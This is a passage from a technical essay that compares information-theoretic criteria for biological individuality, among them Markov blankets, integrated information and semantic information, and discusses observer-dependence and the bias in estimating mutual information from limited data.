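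The algorithm also followed a flame along a fuse. Critics had used flames, which keep burning new material, as a counterexample to Markov blankets. The algorithm labelled the burning part as the object and the front and back of the reaction zone as the boundary. In some runs it labelled the burnt section as the object instead, but these scored lower.

The other results are harder to interpret as a list of individuals. In one test, a single point moved around the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one lobe and "environment" near the other. In a simulated cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed up to eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The same membrane therefore counted as two objects at different stages, and no label corresponded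 to the whole cell. The algorithm seems to find distinct kinds of behaviour, which sometimes correspond to distinct things.

Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that their labels have metaphysical significance. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, likewise notes that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data best support but doesn't explain what that blanket means.

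### When knowing the boundary makes things worse

In Beck and Ramstead's equations, the inside and the outside never act on each other directly, but both can act on the blanket. The inside and the outside can therefore still be dependent once you know the blanket's whole history, although Beck and Ramstead infer that they are independent. Suppose the inside and the outside are each a coin that someone tosses every minute, and the blanket is a lamp that lights if the coins match. Knowing whether the lamp is lit raises the dependence between the coins from 0 to 1 bit per toss.

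The inference works if no blanket variable responds directly to both sides. Receptors that respond only to the outside and flagella that respond only to the inside would meet this condition, but the lamp doesn't.

Pearson found a similar problem in the Gray–Scott model, a simulation of two reacting chemicals. The chemicals form spots that grow, divide and die when crowded, so they look like good candidates for simple individuals. Pearson took 96,315 snapshots of single spots and, in each, compared the average concentration of one chemical in the spot's core with its average in a ring just outside. He used the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket.

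The inside and the outside shared 0.11 bits of information. Knowing the flow raised this to 0.19 bits. According to Pearson, this is because the flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, just as the lamp depends on both coins. Knowing the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow lowered the shared information by only about a fifth.

Pearson then tried a thicker blanket, a band of the surrounding chemicals just beyond the spot's edge, and measured the dependence between the spot and the area beyond the band. He repeated the test on disks of the same size in places with no spot. The spots have a radius of about 21 pixels. The table shows his results converted to bits.

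| Width of the band | Spots | Disks with no spot |
|---|---|---|
| no band, flow only | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 pixels | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 pixels | 0.05 | 0 |
| 24 pixels | 0 | 0 |

A band about as thick as the spot's radius works as a blanket. But a thinner one is enough for a disk with no spot, so having a blanket doesn't distinguish a spot from an arbitrary patch of the chemicals. In both cases, the blanket exists because chemicals diffuse over short distances.

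Defenders can reply that Pearson tested rough summaries at single moments, while a blanket might need the full history. He acknowledges these limits and claims only that a thin blanket at the edge fails. He also calculated a version of Friston's free energy for each spot. It rose before division and fell afterwards, as one might hope for a living thing. However, its average course through the life cycle closely matched that of a simple measure of how far a spot's profile differs from the average profile (correlation 0.93). The rise and fall in free energy is therefore poor evidence that the spots infer anything.

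### Integrated information and the exclusion rule

Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi began. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out its latest major version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. It draws boundaries by intervention. You take a set of units in their present state and work out how strongly that state determines the set's next state. Then you cut some of the connections between the units, feed noise into the cut ends, and work it out again. For effects, the damage is

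p log₂(p / p_cut),

where p is the probability of the next state that the set specifies most strongly, and p_cut is the probability of the same state after the cut. For two lamps that copy each other every minute, p = 1. If you cut the connection from one lamp to the other, the second lamp is right only half the time, so the damage is 1 bit.

The set's score depends on the cut that does the least damage, after a correction for the size of the cut. The theory repeats the procedure backwards in time, for causes, and keeps the smaller of the two results. If some cut does no damage, the score is zero and the set isn't a single thing.

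Using integrated information to draw the boundary avoids the main problem with maximizing A*, which is that A* never falls as the system grows. Adding an unrelated coin to a system reduces its integrated information to zero, because separating the coin from the rest loses no information.

The *exclusion* rule then removes overlaps. Among candidates that share any units, only the one with the highest score counts as an individual. Suppose lamps A and B copy each other, lamps C and D copy each other, and each pair occasionally affects the other. The four lamps together have a positive score, but each pair scores higher because separating the two pairs changes little. The set of four therefore doesn't count. If the links between the pairs became strong enough, the set of four would score higher and count instead of the pairs.

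By the same rule, a body is an individual only if it scores higher than all of its cells, and then none of the cells are individuals. This contradicts Krakauer and colleagues' assumption that a body and its cells can all be individuals. Oddly, the rule also implies that a cell could stop being an individual because links elsewhere in the body grew stronger, even if nothing inside the cell changed.

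The rule makes more sense for consciousness. Its defenders argue that an experience has definite borders, so a person has one experience rather than a separate one for every overlapping part of the brain. Organisms have no obvious parallel, and a biologist could use the score without the rule. In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) took a step towards this by looking for local maxima of integration in a network of on/off units that models the fission yeast cell cycle. They found a non-trivial causal structure and suggested that stable causal borders could help distinguish living systems from non-living ones. If a local maximum only has to score higher than slightly larger and slightly smaller sets, a cell and the body it belongs to could both qualify.

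Two difficulties remain even without exclusion. Doubrovinski notes that the theory analyses a system at a single moment, so it doesn't follow individuals as their material changes or as they divide, and that its results depend on the choice of units and level of detail.

### Patterns that move

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation in dynamical systems*, address the problem that a moving organism doesn't occupy a fixed set of variables. They imagine a model of the entire biosphere. An organism in this model also exchanges matter with its surroundings, and in another run it could behave differently or not exist at all.

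Instead of a fixed set of variables, they propose patterns in space and time. A pattern lists particular values at particular places and times, such as "cell 5 is on at step 1 and cell 6 is on at step 2". It can therefore move across a grid and be made of different cells at each step. To test whether a pattern x belongs together, you compare its probability with the product of the probabilities of its parts:

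ι(x) = the smallest value of log₂[p(x) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)] over all ways of splitting x.

The pattern counts as integrated if ι is positive, meaning that however you split the pattern, the whole is more likely than its parts would be to occur together by coincidence. For example, an untouched coin has a probability of 1/2 of showing heads for three minutes. If you separate the first minute from the other two, each part also has a probability of 1/2, so their product is 1/4. The whole is twice as likely as that, which gives 1 bit. No other split gives less, so ι is 1 bit.

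A pattern that covers several moments has its identity over time built in. Martin Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), contrasts this with Friston's use of Markov blankets. In a 2013 simulation of interacting particles, Friston calculated a new blanket at each moment, based on which particles were affecting one another. The thesis objects that he gave no argument for treating successive blankets as the same entity and no rule for what happens when blankets collide.

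The main objection is that too many patterns qualify. The coin's heads at minutes 1 and 3 also form an integrated pattern, as do its heads at minutes 1 and 2, although everyone would say there is only one coin. The definition also doesn't require a pattern to maintain itself, so the coin qualifies as easily as an organism would. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani can reply that they intended these patterns as building blocks for a definition of agents, which would add further requirements. This is a reasonable defence, but those requirements would then mostly determine which patterns count as individuals.

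### Information that a system needs

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing.

Suppose every hare in a population remembers which of four valleys has food (2 bits) and which of two colours the rocks there are (1 bit). To find out how much of this information the hares need, you first let them live normally and measure their *viability*, or how well they stay in existence. Then you scramble some of the correlations between the hares and their environment, without changing how common each memory or each environment is, and measure viability again. Scrambling the rock colours makes no difference, but scrambling the valleys sends three-quarters of the hares to the wrong place,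 where they starve. The semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that leaves viability unchanged, which here is 2 of the 3 bits.

In *Semantic Information in a Model of a Resource Gathering Agent*, Sowinski and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a simulated forager. They scrambled the correlations by adding noise to the forager's sensor. Up to a certain level, the noise had little or no effect on the forager's expected lifetime, but beyond that level the expected lifetime fell sharply. The forager could therefore do without some of the information from its sensor.

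It's less clear how to measure viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy, because living things stay within a narrow range of states. But if a model records only whether each hare is alive or dead, a population of dead hares has zero entropy, the best possible score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can reply that a real carcass decays into a huge number of possible states, so its entropy rises in a sufficiently detailed model. Researchers can also choose another measure, as Sowinski and colleagues did with expected lifetime. Either way, researchers have to decide what counts as continuing to exist, and for a colony or a company that is close to deciding what the individual is.

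The method also starts with a division into system and environment. An observer could compare divisions by their semantic information, but this would require the same enormous search as A*.

### Two coins and a glider

A search for the highest A* joins the two unrelated, untouched coins, which make a useful common test. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani analysed two constant, independent bits with their own measure in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (2017). The other entries below are derived from the definitions, not taken from published tests of this case.

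| Criterion | One coin | Both coins as one individual | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 1 bit | 2 bits | own calculation |
| Markov blanket | passes | passes | own reasoning |
| integrated information | depends on a convention | 0 | own reasoning |
| spatiotemporal pattern | 1 bit | 0 | published case |
| semantic information | 0 | 0 | own reasoning |

The blanket condition allows the coins to be treated as one unit or two, because they are independent of each other and of everything else, so an empty blanket is enough. Integrated information and spatiotemporal patterns both separate the coins, since splitting the pair loses nothing. Whether a single coin then has any integrated information depends on whether you may cut a unit's effect on itself.

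The spatiotemporal-pattern criterion also gives the correct result for the other two pairs from the boundary search. The tossed coin forms no integrated pattern, either alone or with the untouched coin. The parity pair does form one. Its four faces over two minutes have a probability of 1/8, while the probabilities of the parts multiply to 1/16 however the faces are split, so ι is 1 bit.

Semantic information is zero because the coins have no correlations with their surroundings to scramble, although each coin has the highest A* possible for a coin. An organism plausibly needs both kinds of information, about itself and about its surroundings.

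A glider in the Game of Life is a harder case because it moves. Under the rules given in *Biological arrow of time* (2024), a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A glider travels one cell diagonally every four steps, so it soon leaves a fixed window of cells, and A* for that window describes the window rather than the glider.

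Markov blankets are easy to find in the Game of Life. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) points out that each cell's eight neighbours form its boundary, since they are the only other cells that affect its next state. It follows that if the grid starts out random, the inside of a ring two cells wide is independent of the outside, given the ring's history. The inner layer never responds directly to the outside, nor the outer layer to the inside. In a ring one cell wide, the same cells respond to both sides, so conditioning on their history can make the two sides dependent, as in the example of the lamp and the two coins. But the wider ring works around any block of cells, with or without a glider, so it doesn't pick out the glider, just as Pearson's bands didn't pick out his spots.

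*Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) used effective information, a measure related to integrated information, to compare ways of grouping cells across space and time. Groupings that followed the glider's path captured its behaviour better than those that didn't. This doesn't establish that a glider would satisfy the exclusion rule, which would require its cells to score higher than every overlapping set.

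A spatiotemporal pattern can follow the glider across the grid, but the calculation requires a lot of computing time. A box of 3 by 3 cells followed for four steps contains 36 values, which can be split in about 4 × 10³⁰ ways.

On an otherwise empty grid, a glider has no semantic information, because there is nothing for its state to be correlated with. Suppose someone scatters debris on many grids and launches a glider along a clear path on each. If a glider's state includes its position and direction, that state is correlated with the debris, and scrambling the correlation would make some gliders crash. The glider's semantic information is then positive, although the glider works exactly as before and whoever launched it did the aiming.

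## How much do the verdicts depend on the observer's choices?

An observer has to make several choices before computing any score:

- which variables to measure, and which of them count as separate;
- how finely to record each one;
- how long to wait between one state and the next;
- which runs, times or copies to average over;
- how to define shared information, if the scores are to be split into parts.

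Krakauer and colleagues think observers can know little in advance about which variables and time scales to use. They expect the search for the individual to lend "relative support" to some choices over others. This works only if bad choices score worse than good ones, which often isn't the case in small examples.

### The same coins in different variables

In the parity pair, someone tosses coin x every minute and then sets coin y so that the number of heads stays odd if it began odd and even if it began even. The rule that compares a whole with its parts joined these coins because the pair carries 1 bit of information about its future, while neither coin carries any alone.

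Suppose another observer records x and the parity, p = x XOR y, instead of x and y. This loses no information, because anyone who knows x and p can work out y. But p never changes, while x is a new toss every minute, so p has an A* of 1, x has an A* of 0, and the two together have an A* of 1. Since the pair predicts no more than its parts, the individual is now p alone rather than a pair of variables.

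An untouched coin next to a tossed coin produces the same data as p and x, and the same rule classified those two coins as separate. The recoding also works in reverse, since recording the tossed coin and the XOR of both coins gives the parity pair. So two of the three test cases in the boundary search were one system described in two ways. The rule gave the right result for both only because the observer had already decided which variables were the coins.

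Ignoring names and order, two on/off variables can describe the four joint states of two coins in three ways, two of which include p. Four such variables can describe the sixteen joint states of four coins in about 54 billion ways. Martin Biehl asked in Quanta Magazine how people can be confident that they aren't missing "tons of hidden individuals". With this many recodings, a search could just as easily find far too many individuals.

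The same problem arises beyond XOR, in the two neighbouring rooms that warm each other. If the noise is independent and equally strong in both rooms, each room has an nC of about 0.02 bits, while the sum and the difference of the temperatures both have an nC of zero. The sum is just twice the average temperature, so it is an ordinary variable, even though the parity of two coins may look artificial.

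### How closely to look

Across many tables, the untouched coin has an A* of 1 bit. Suppose each coin also has one of 1,024 equally common scratch patterns, which never change and are independent of which face is up. If the observer records the scratches as well as the face, the coin's A* rises to 11 bits. A coin described in detail can therefore score higher than an ant colony described roughly.

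A coarser description can never raise A* or A, so the finest description always scores highest or ties, just as the largest system does. One could instead divide A* by the entropy, since Krakauer and colleagues look for information transmission close to its maximum. This ratio is sometimes higher for coarser descriptions. In the original two-weather town, it is 27% for an observer who records four kinds of day and 53% for one who records only dry and wet.

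The value of A also depends on how much of the environment the observer records, and recording more can raise or lower it. Recording the snow lowers A for the hare's coat from 0.53 to 0, while recording the tosses raises A for the coin a stranger turns over from 0 to 1. Rajpal and colleagues caution that the "environment" in their scores is only the other species, and that their model leaves out the physical surroundings.

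Bourrat points out that an observer can always summarize a fine record into a coarse one later, but can't recover the lost details without new measurements or assumptions. That is a good reason to record as much detail as possible. However, measuring the cells of a tightly integrated organism often alters the organism, so a coarse record may be the only one available.

### How long to wait

For two lamps that copy each other every minute, the causal score Â is 0 over one minute and 1 bit over two. If each lamp starts on or off at random, independently of the other, A* and A also rise from 0 to 1 bit, and nC falls from 1 to 0. A lamp seems entirely driven by its environment when observed every minute, but can't be told apart from the coin nobody touches when observed every two minutes.

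The time step can also change which of two candidates looks more like an individual. Suppose lamps of one kind each have a 1% chance per minute of switching between on and off. Lamps of another kind have a permanent setting, on or off, but they flicker, so each has a 10% chance in any minute of showing the wrong state. Half the lamps of the first kind start on, and half of the second kind are set to on.

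| Time between observations | A* of the drifting lamp | A* of the flickering lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 10 minutes | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 1 hour | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0.32 |

The drifting lamp scores higher for time steps of up to 22 minutes, and the flickering lamp scores higher for longer ones. The lamps themselves behave the same way whichever step the observer chooses.

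Krakauer and colleagues call the choice of time scale critical and say that the regularities probably won't show over very short or very long steps. The drifting lamp supports this for long steps. Over very short steps, the more common problem is that anything that changes gradually looks regular, as the swimming cells did, so the score no longer separates good candidates from bad ones.

Bourrat accepts that individuality may be relative to a time scale. If several groupings of cells predict equally well at one time step, he would compare them at shorter and longer ones. He doubts that any grouping stays adequate across widely different time steps, and expects that longer steps will often require groupings that leave out more detail. On this view, a cell could be the right unit over minutes and a whole organism the right unit over years.

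### Which cases to average over

A trait that never varies adds nothing to A*, even though it persists perfectly. Leg number, for example, adds nothing in a study where every ant has six legs throughout. It would contribute 0.08 bits if one ant in a hundred had lost a leg before the study began, and 1 bit if half the animals were spiders, which have eight legs.

Krakauer and colleagues quote the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who marvelled that the whole visible pattern of an organism passes from parent to child for centuries without appreciable change. Their scores exclude the part of that pattern that every organism in the study shares.

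They could reply that information theory is about telling possibilities apart, and that a feature common to every case doesn't help with that. That fairly describes what the scores measure, but it means that a biologist can raise an ant's score by adding spiders to the sample.

### What counts as shared

The definition of shared information leaves A*, A and nC alone, but it can reverse their interpretation. The definitions of Williams and Beer and of Bertschinger and colleagues disagree about a target of two independent coins when each source shows a different one. A system of this kind could consist of one coin that lies untouched and another that someone sets every minute to match E, which is a new toss each time. A*, A and nC are all 1 bit, but the parts differ:

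| Part | Williams and Beer | Bertschinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| unique to the system | 0 | 1 |
| shared | 1 | 0 |
| synergistic | 1 | 0 |
| unique to the environment | 0 | 1 |

Krakauer and colleagues read shared information as adaptation, unique information as memory, and synergy as regulation. On that reading, the first definition describes a system that is adapted to its environment and regulates itself, but has no memory. The second describes a system with 1 bit of memory that takes in another bit from outside. The second description is clearly better here, since the untouched coin only retains its previous state. If U_S measures autonomy, as Ingel and colleagues speculated, the system has no autonomy under the first definition and 1 bit under the second.

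Simple cases like this one can help rule out a bad definition, but they don't settle which of the remaining definitions to use. Bourrat leaves the decomposition out of his own account because researchers haven't agreed on a replacement for Williams and Beer's version.

### Discovered or described?

According to Quanta Magazine, David Krakauer wants to identify biological units objectively, from a system's own dynamics and without outside bias. In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues likewise promised to detect evolved individuals rather than assume that they exist. But in a Santa Fe Institute news release about the 2020 article, Krakauer said that "what we find depends on what the observer is capable of seeing."

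These statements are compatible if the observer's choices work like a choice of instrument. Krakauer and colleagues compare their measures to infrared, which reveals patterns that visible light doesn't. Those patterns exist whether or not anyone has an infrared camera. The comparison suits grain and time step fairly well, since a slow process is invisible to someone who watches for only a second. It suits the choice of variables less well, because both observers of the parity pair have complete information and still disagree about whether the individual has one part or two.

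Bourrat takes a more relaxed view. He treats a level as a level of description, and counts it as a strength of the theory that it singles out no level as the real one. He quotes the philosopher James Griesemer, who says that concepts of individuality are partly about processes in the world and partly about how we track them. This may be the most defensible reading of the formulas, but Krakauer and colleagues seem to want more. They ask whether ant colonies and viruses are individuals only because of human perceptual bias, or are real in a deeper physical sense, and Bourrat's reading doesn't answer that question.

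Another possibility is that natural selection is the observer that matters. Krakauer and colleagues write that selection separates individuals from their background, and that some individuals may be visible to selection but hard for people to detect. The choice of variables would then be a biological question, because only differences that affect survival and reproduction would count.

The formulas don't include selection, however, and adding it could make the theory circular. Biologists often describe selection with the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average value to how the trait varies with fitness. Krakauer and colleagues note that the equation's accuracy depends on how the population is divided into groups, and they suggest that their theory could supply the division. If so, the theory can't also rely on selection to make that division. Selection also wouldn't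 help determine whether a tornado is an individual, or help a visitor to an exoplanet who knows nothing about the history of life there.

An organism might also be its own observer, much as Flack proposes for its parts. But Maxwell Ramstead told Quanta Magazine that he doubts an organism could use these particular measures to maintain its existence, because it may not have access to the information they require.

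### Agency and frames of reference

A similar dispute concerns agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame. They start from four conditions for agency, and argue that each depends on a prior commitment:

- *A boundary.* Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
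- *Being the source of its own actions.* Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the model includes.
- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as wanting 20°.
- *Adapting to its inputs.* A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

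The points about boundaries and causal variables also apply directly to individuality. The parity pair illustrates the point about boundaries more precisely than Bohr's stick does, and calculating Bourrat's causal score Â requires choosing causal variables. The point about goals doesn't apply, because the scores are defined without reference to goals. Adaptation matters only for interpreting the scores, and the definition of shared information already makes that interpretation difficult.

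Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem different from the other conditions, because choosing it can just mean saying which system you are asking about. That is a reasonable defence for a theory of agency, but not for a theory of individuality that is supposed to find the boundary, because the boundary would then be both a premise and the result.

Their argument is philosophical, and they neither define reference frames mathematically nor say how to choose one. They also call the choices arbitrary, but the answer can depend on a choice without that choice being arbitrary. An object's speed depends on the frame too, but physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, so observers in different frames don't really disagree. Individuality scores would be much more credible if they had similar rules.

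### What observers can agree on

Some of the observer's choices don't affect the verdicts. Renaming states changes nothing as long as no states merge, so a temperature can be recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An observer can also jointly recode all the variables inside S, and jointly recode all those inside E, without changing A*, A or nC.

The names can also change from one step to the next without affecting the scores, so a coin that someone turns over every minute without fail has the same scores as one that nobody touches. This is odd for a coin but useful for living things. Although a butterfly looks nothing like the caterpillar it came from, A* counts any differences among the caterpillars that carry over to the butterflies.

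The agreement ends when a recoding mixes S with E. If the boundary runs between x and y, both coins score 0 on every measure. If it runs between p and x, p has an A* and an A of 1. All observers who record the whole pair at this time step, over the same ensemble, find that 1 bit lasts, but they disagree about what carries it. A realist could say that the lasting bit is real and the number of its parts depends on the description. That seems right to me about the information, but it means no longer treating the boundary as real, and biologists need a boundary to count individuals.

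Doubrovinski's definitions have the same limit. He proves that computable renamings of cells and their states don't affect the definitions, apart from small shifts in the tolerance k. A recoding that merges several cells into one may change the results, partly because he measures a window's size by counting cells. He suggests measuring size in bits instead, but hasn't checked whether his main results would still hold. He also argues that no definition of this kind could give the same results under every possible recoding of the whole grid, because a run described that freely has no parts, so nobody could tell two copies from one.

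He therefore takes it as given which things someone can set independently. This works well for the coins. In the parity pair, someone can turn over x or y separately but can't change p without turning over a coin, so x and y are the variables and the pair is the individual. With an untouched coin and a tossed coin, someone can turn over each separately, so the two don't form one individual. The two systems produce equivalent data but differ in what someone can set independently.

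The variables someone can set may still depend on their equipment. With a heater in each room, the natural variables are the two temperatures, but a single boiler that warms both rooms equally can set only their sum. The exoplanet visitor, who has only a table of measurements, can't use this approach without going out and changing things.

An observer who can't intervene can still check whether a verdict is stable across different choices. Bourrat trusts a grouping of cells more if it works for many traits, and Doubrovinski trusts a split more if it holds over a wide range of tolerances. The same test makes sense for time steps and grain. It is less useful for variables, because someone has to decide which recodings are reasonable. In two of the three ways to describe the parity pair, the individual is p alone, so going with the majority of descriptions would rule out the pair. Verdicts are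 also less likely to be stable in the cases where biologists most need help, such as lichens and viruses, than in cases where they already agree, such as fruit flies.

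## Can the quantities be estimated from real data?

The coins, lamps and thermostats have known probabilities, so we can calculate their scores exactly. A biologist must estimate the scores from a finite record, and the most obvious method overestimates them on average.

### Why counting overestimates

The obvious method is to count how often each combination of states occurs and use these frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Suppose someone tosses two unrelated coins twice. There is a 25% chance that both coins change face between the tosses. The coins then seem perfectly related, and counting gives 1 bit of mutual information. Otherwise at least one coin shows the same face both times, and counting gives 0. The average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. Since an estimate from counts can't be negative, no underestimates balance the overestimates.

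Treves and Panzeri (1995), in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average error as a series in 1/N, where N is the number of observations. If X and Y are independent, the first term is

(number of X states − 1)(number of Y states − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

For A*, X is the system's present state and Y is its next state. Each extra on/off variable doubles the number of possible states for both X and Y, which roughly quadruples the error. The table shows the error with 10,000 observations for groups of fair coins tossed every minute. The true A* is 0 in every row.

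| Coins in the group | Combinations of present and next state | Error from the formula (bits) | Actual average error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 75 | 6.6 |

The formula stops working at eight coins because there are more combinations than observations. With ten coins it gives 75 bits, although ten coins can carry at most 10 bits.

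Estimation error alone therefore makes larger candidates look more individual. The true A* also never falls as a system grows, so the error is in the same direction as the real effect. If we searched these coins for the group with the highest estimated A*, we would pick the largest group, even though the coins can't be used to predict anything.

Dividing by the number of variables doesn't remove the bias, because the error per coin still rises from 0.004 bits for four coins to 0.66 for ten. Rajpal and colleagues divide by group size to offset such bias in their simulated ecosystem. Their estimates use only correlations, which makes the error much smaller, about K²/(2N ln 2) bits for K species and N runs, or 0.003 bits for six species and 10,000 runs. Dividing by K still leaves an error that grows with group size, but it is probably too small to explain their results.

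The scores that involve the environment need even more data. Suppose S and E each consist of four fair coins, again with 10,000 observations. Estimating A means splitting the record by the 16 states of E, so each part has a sixteenth of the data and 16 times the error. The first-order error is 0.016 bits for A* but 0.26 bits for A, which gives an NTIC of −0.24 bits, so pure noise would look synergistic. The error for nC is also 0.26 bits, so a perfectly closed system would look open. According to *Finite sampling bias correction for discrete partial information decomposition* (2025), neuroscientists have largely overlooked this upward bias when they split information into shared, unique and synergistic parts.

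### Correcting the counts

One remedy is to estimate the error and subtract it. In *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, Panzeri and Treves (1996) derived corrections that worked over a broad range of conditions in simulations. In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) compared several corrections for recordings of neurons. They recommend combining a method that shuffles the data with one of the general corrections, which gave unbiased estimates even with only as many trials per stimulus as there were possible responses.

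An individuality score still requires a lot of data. If the present state is treated as the stimulus and the next state as the response, eight on/off variables need about 256 observations of each of the 256 present states, or 65,536 in total, and more if some states are rare.

Paninski (2003) warns that bias can remain after correction, and that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error of the most common methods. Some intervals hold for any distribution, but they need a lot of data to be narrow. A formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) implies that estimating the mutual information between two on/off variables to within 0.1 bits, with 95% confidence, takes about 265,000 observations. Estimating the A* of six on/off variables takes about 440 million. These are worst-case figures. Most real data would need far fewer observations for the same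 accuracy, but a researcher can't assume this without knowing something about the distribution.

### Assuming a normal distribution

Researchers can also assume that the variables follow a joint normal distribution. They then need to estimate only the correlations, which takes much less data than estimating a full table of probabilities.

The Gaussian assumption fails badly for XOR, as it did for the parity pair. For the coin a stranger turns over, a Gaussian estimate gives 0 for both A and nC, although both are actually 1 bit. More data doesn't help, because the true correlations are zero.

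Gaussian estimates can also be too high. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested a correlation-based formula on simulated data with known mutual information. The formula was accurate for normally distributed data but failed when they cubed one of the variables. When they converted ten hidden variables into 500 measurements with a nonlinear rule, the estimate rose without limit as they included more correlations.

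### Looking at nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, introduced a method for continuous variables that needs neither boxes to count nor a normal distribution. For each observation, you find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, using X and Y together. Then you count how many observations lie within that distance in X alone (n_X) and in Y alone (n_Y). The estimate is the average of an expression close to

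log₂[kN / (n_X n_Y)].

Suppose there are 1,000 observations, k is 5, and 71 observations are close in X and 71 in Y. If X and Y were unrelated, about 71 × 71 / 1,000 = 5 would be close in both by chance. This matches k, so the expression is about 0. If only 10 are close in each, 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1 would be expected to be close in both by chance. The actual 5 is 50 times as many, which gives 5.6 bits.

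For independent variables, Kraskov and colleagues found no systematic error in their estimates for any distribution they tested. They have no proof that this always holds, but if it does, it removes the worst fault of counting, which is that it gives positive estimates even when the variables share no information.

The method works poorly when the variables are very closely related, because it assumes that observations are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) illustrates this with strongly correlated points, which lie close to a diagonal and leave most of the neighbourhood empty. Short time steps produce this pattern because a cell's speed changes little from one step to the next. The estimate also has an upper limit, which is about 10.4 bits for 10,000 observations and k = 8, however much information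 there is.

Abdelaleem and colleagues write that traditional methods, including this one, often break down beyond about ten variables. The A* of five continuous variables already involves ten, because each variable is measured now and again a step later.

*Community First Theory* estimated NTIC for swimming *Tetrahymena* cells with a nearest-neighbour method (k = 8). The choice of k mattered little, since the mean NTIC in the middle of the cells' lives stayed between 0.029 and 0.035 bits for k from 3 to 12. The estimates could still be inaccurate, because NTIC was the difference between about 0.94 and 0.91 bits, and a 3% error in either number would be as large as the result.

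Estimating A and nC also requires a conditional version of the nearest-neighbour method, and a colony's data may mix counts of ants with continuous measurements such as temperature. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the method to conditional estimates from such mixed data.

### Training a neural network

Many neural estimators train a network to distinguish real pairs of observations from pairs matched at random. The more information X carries about Y, the easier this is. These estimators can handle images and other data with thousands of variables, but some can't produce estimates above a certain limit. For InfoNCE, a popular one, the limit is 7 bits if the network processes 128 pairs at a time.

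Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the accuracy of a mutual information estimate depends less on the number of measured variables than on how many hidden variables link X and Y. They simulated pairs of 500-variable measurements that shared 4 bits. When ten hidden variables carried the information, a few hundred observations were enough to estimate it. With 100 hidden variables, about 100,000 observations recovered only part of it, and with 500 hidden variables the estimate stayed far too low.

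This is encouraging for an individual whose parts act together through a few shared variables. But the estimator would give too low a score to an individual held together by many weak interactions, and an observer could wrongly conclude that it lacks individuality.

Neural estimators can also overstate how many hidden variables are needed for prediction. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, showed that a standard design does this and proposed a different design to avoid it. For discrete data, *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) introduced a new neural estimator. Its low-dimensional test used 10,000 observations for training and another 10,000 for testing, and few biologists have that many independent observations of one kind of organism.

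*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of estimator and found "no universal winner". With few variables, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than neural networks that distinguish real from random pairs. Those networks stayed accurate with as few as 500 observations if the mutual information was low, but their estimates couldn't reach high values. Networks that model the data's whole distribution worked better for high values and many variables, but overestimated mutual information when data were scarce.

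The best estimator for a single ant may therefore be a poor one for a colony. Using the same estimator for both produces different errors for each, but using different estimators makes it hard to tell whether the scores differ because the ant and the colony differ or because the estimators do.

### A limit that applies to every method

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no better algorithm can fully solve the problem. Suppose a method takes N independent observations and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. If N is at least 50, the bound it returns will be at most

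2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. A nat is 1.44 bits, so 10,000 observations can guarantee at most about 34 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion observations.

The reason is similar to the birthday problem. A record of N observations with no repeats could come from a source with an astronomical number of states, but a source with only a few times N² states would probably produce no repeats either. Since mutual information can't exceed entropy, a safe estimate can't exceed the entropy of the smaller source, which grows only logarithmically with N.

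This hardly matters for small candidates, since eight on/off variables can't carry more than 8 bits. But a claim that an ant colony, described ant by ant, carries hundreds of bits about its future would need assumptions about how ants behave as well as data, though those assumptions may be reasonable. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator that subtracts one estimated entropy from another, but it has no guarantees for large values.

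### Recordings of living things

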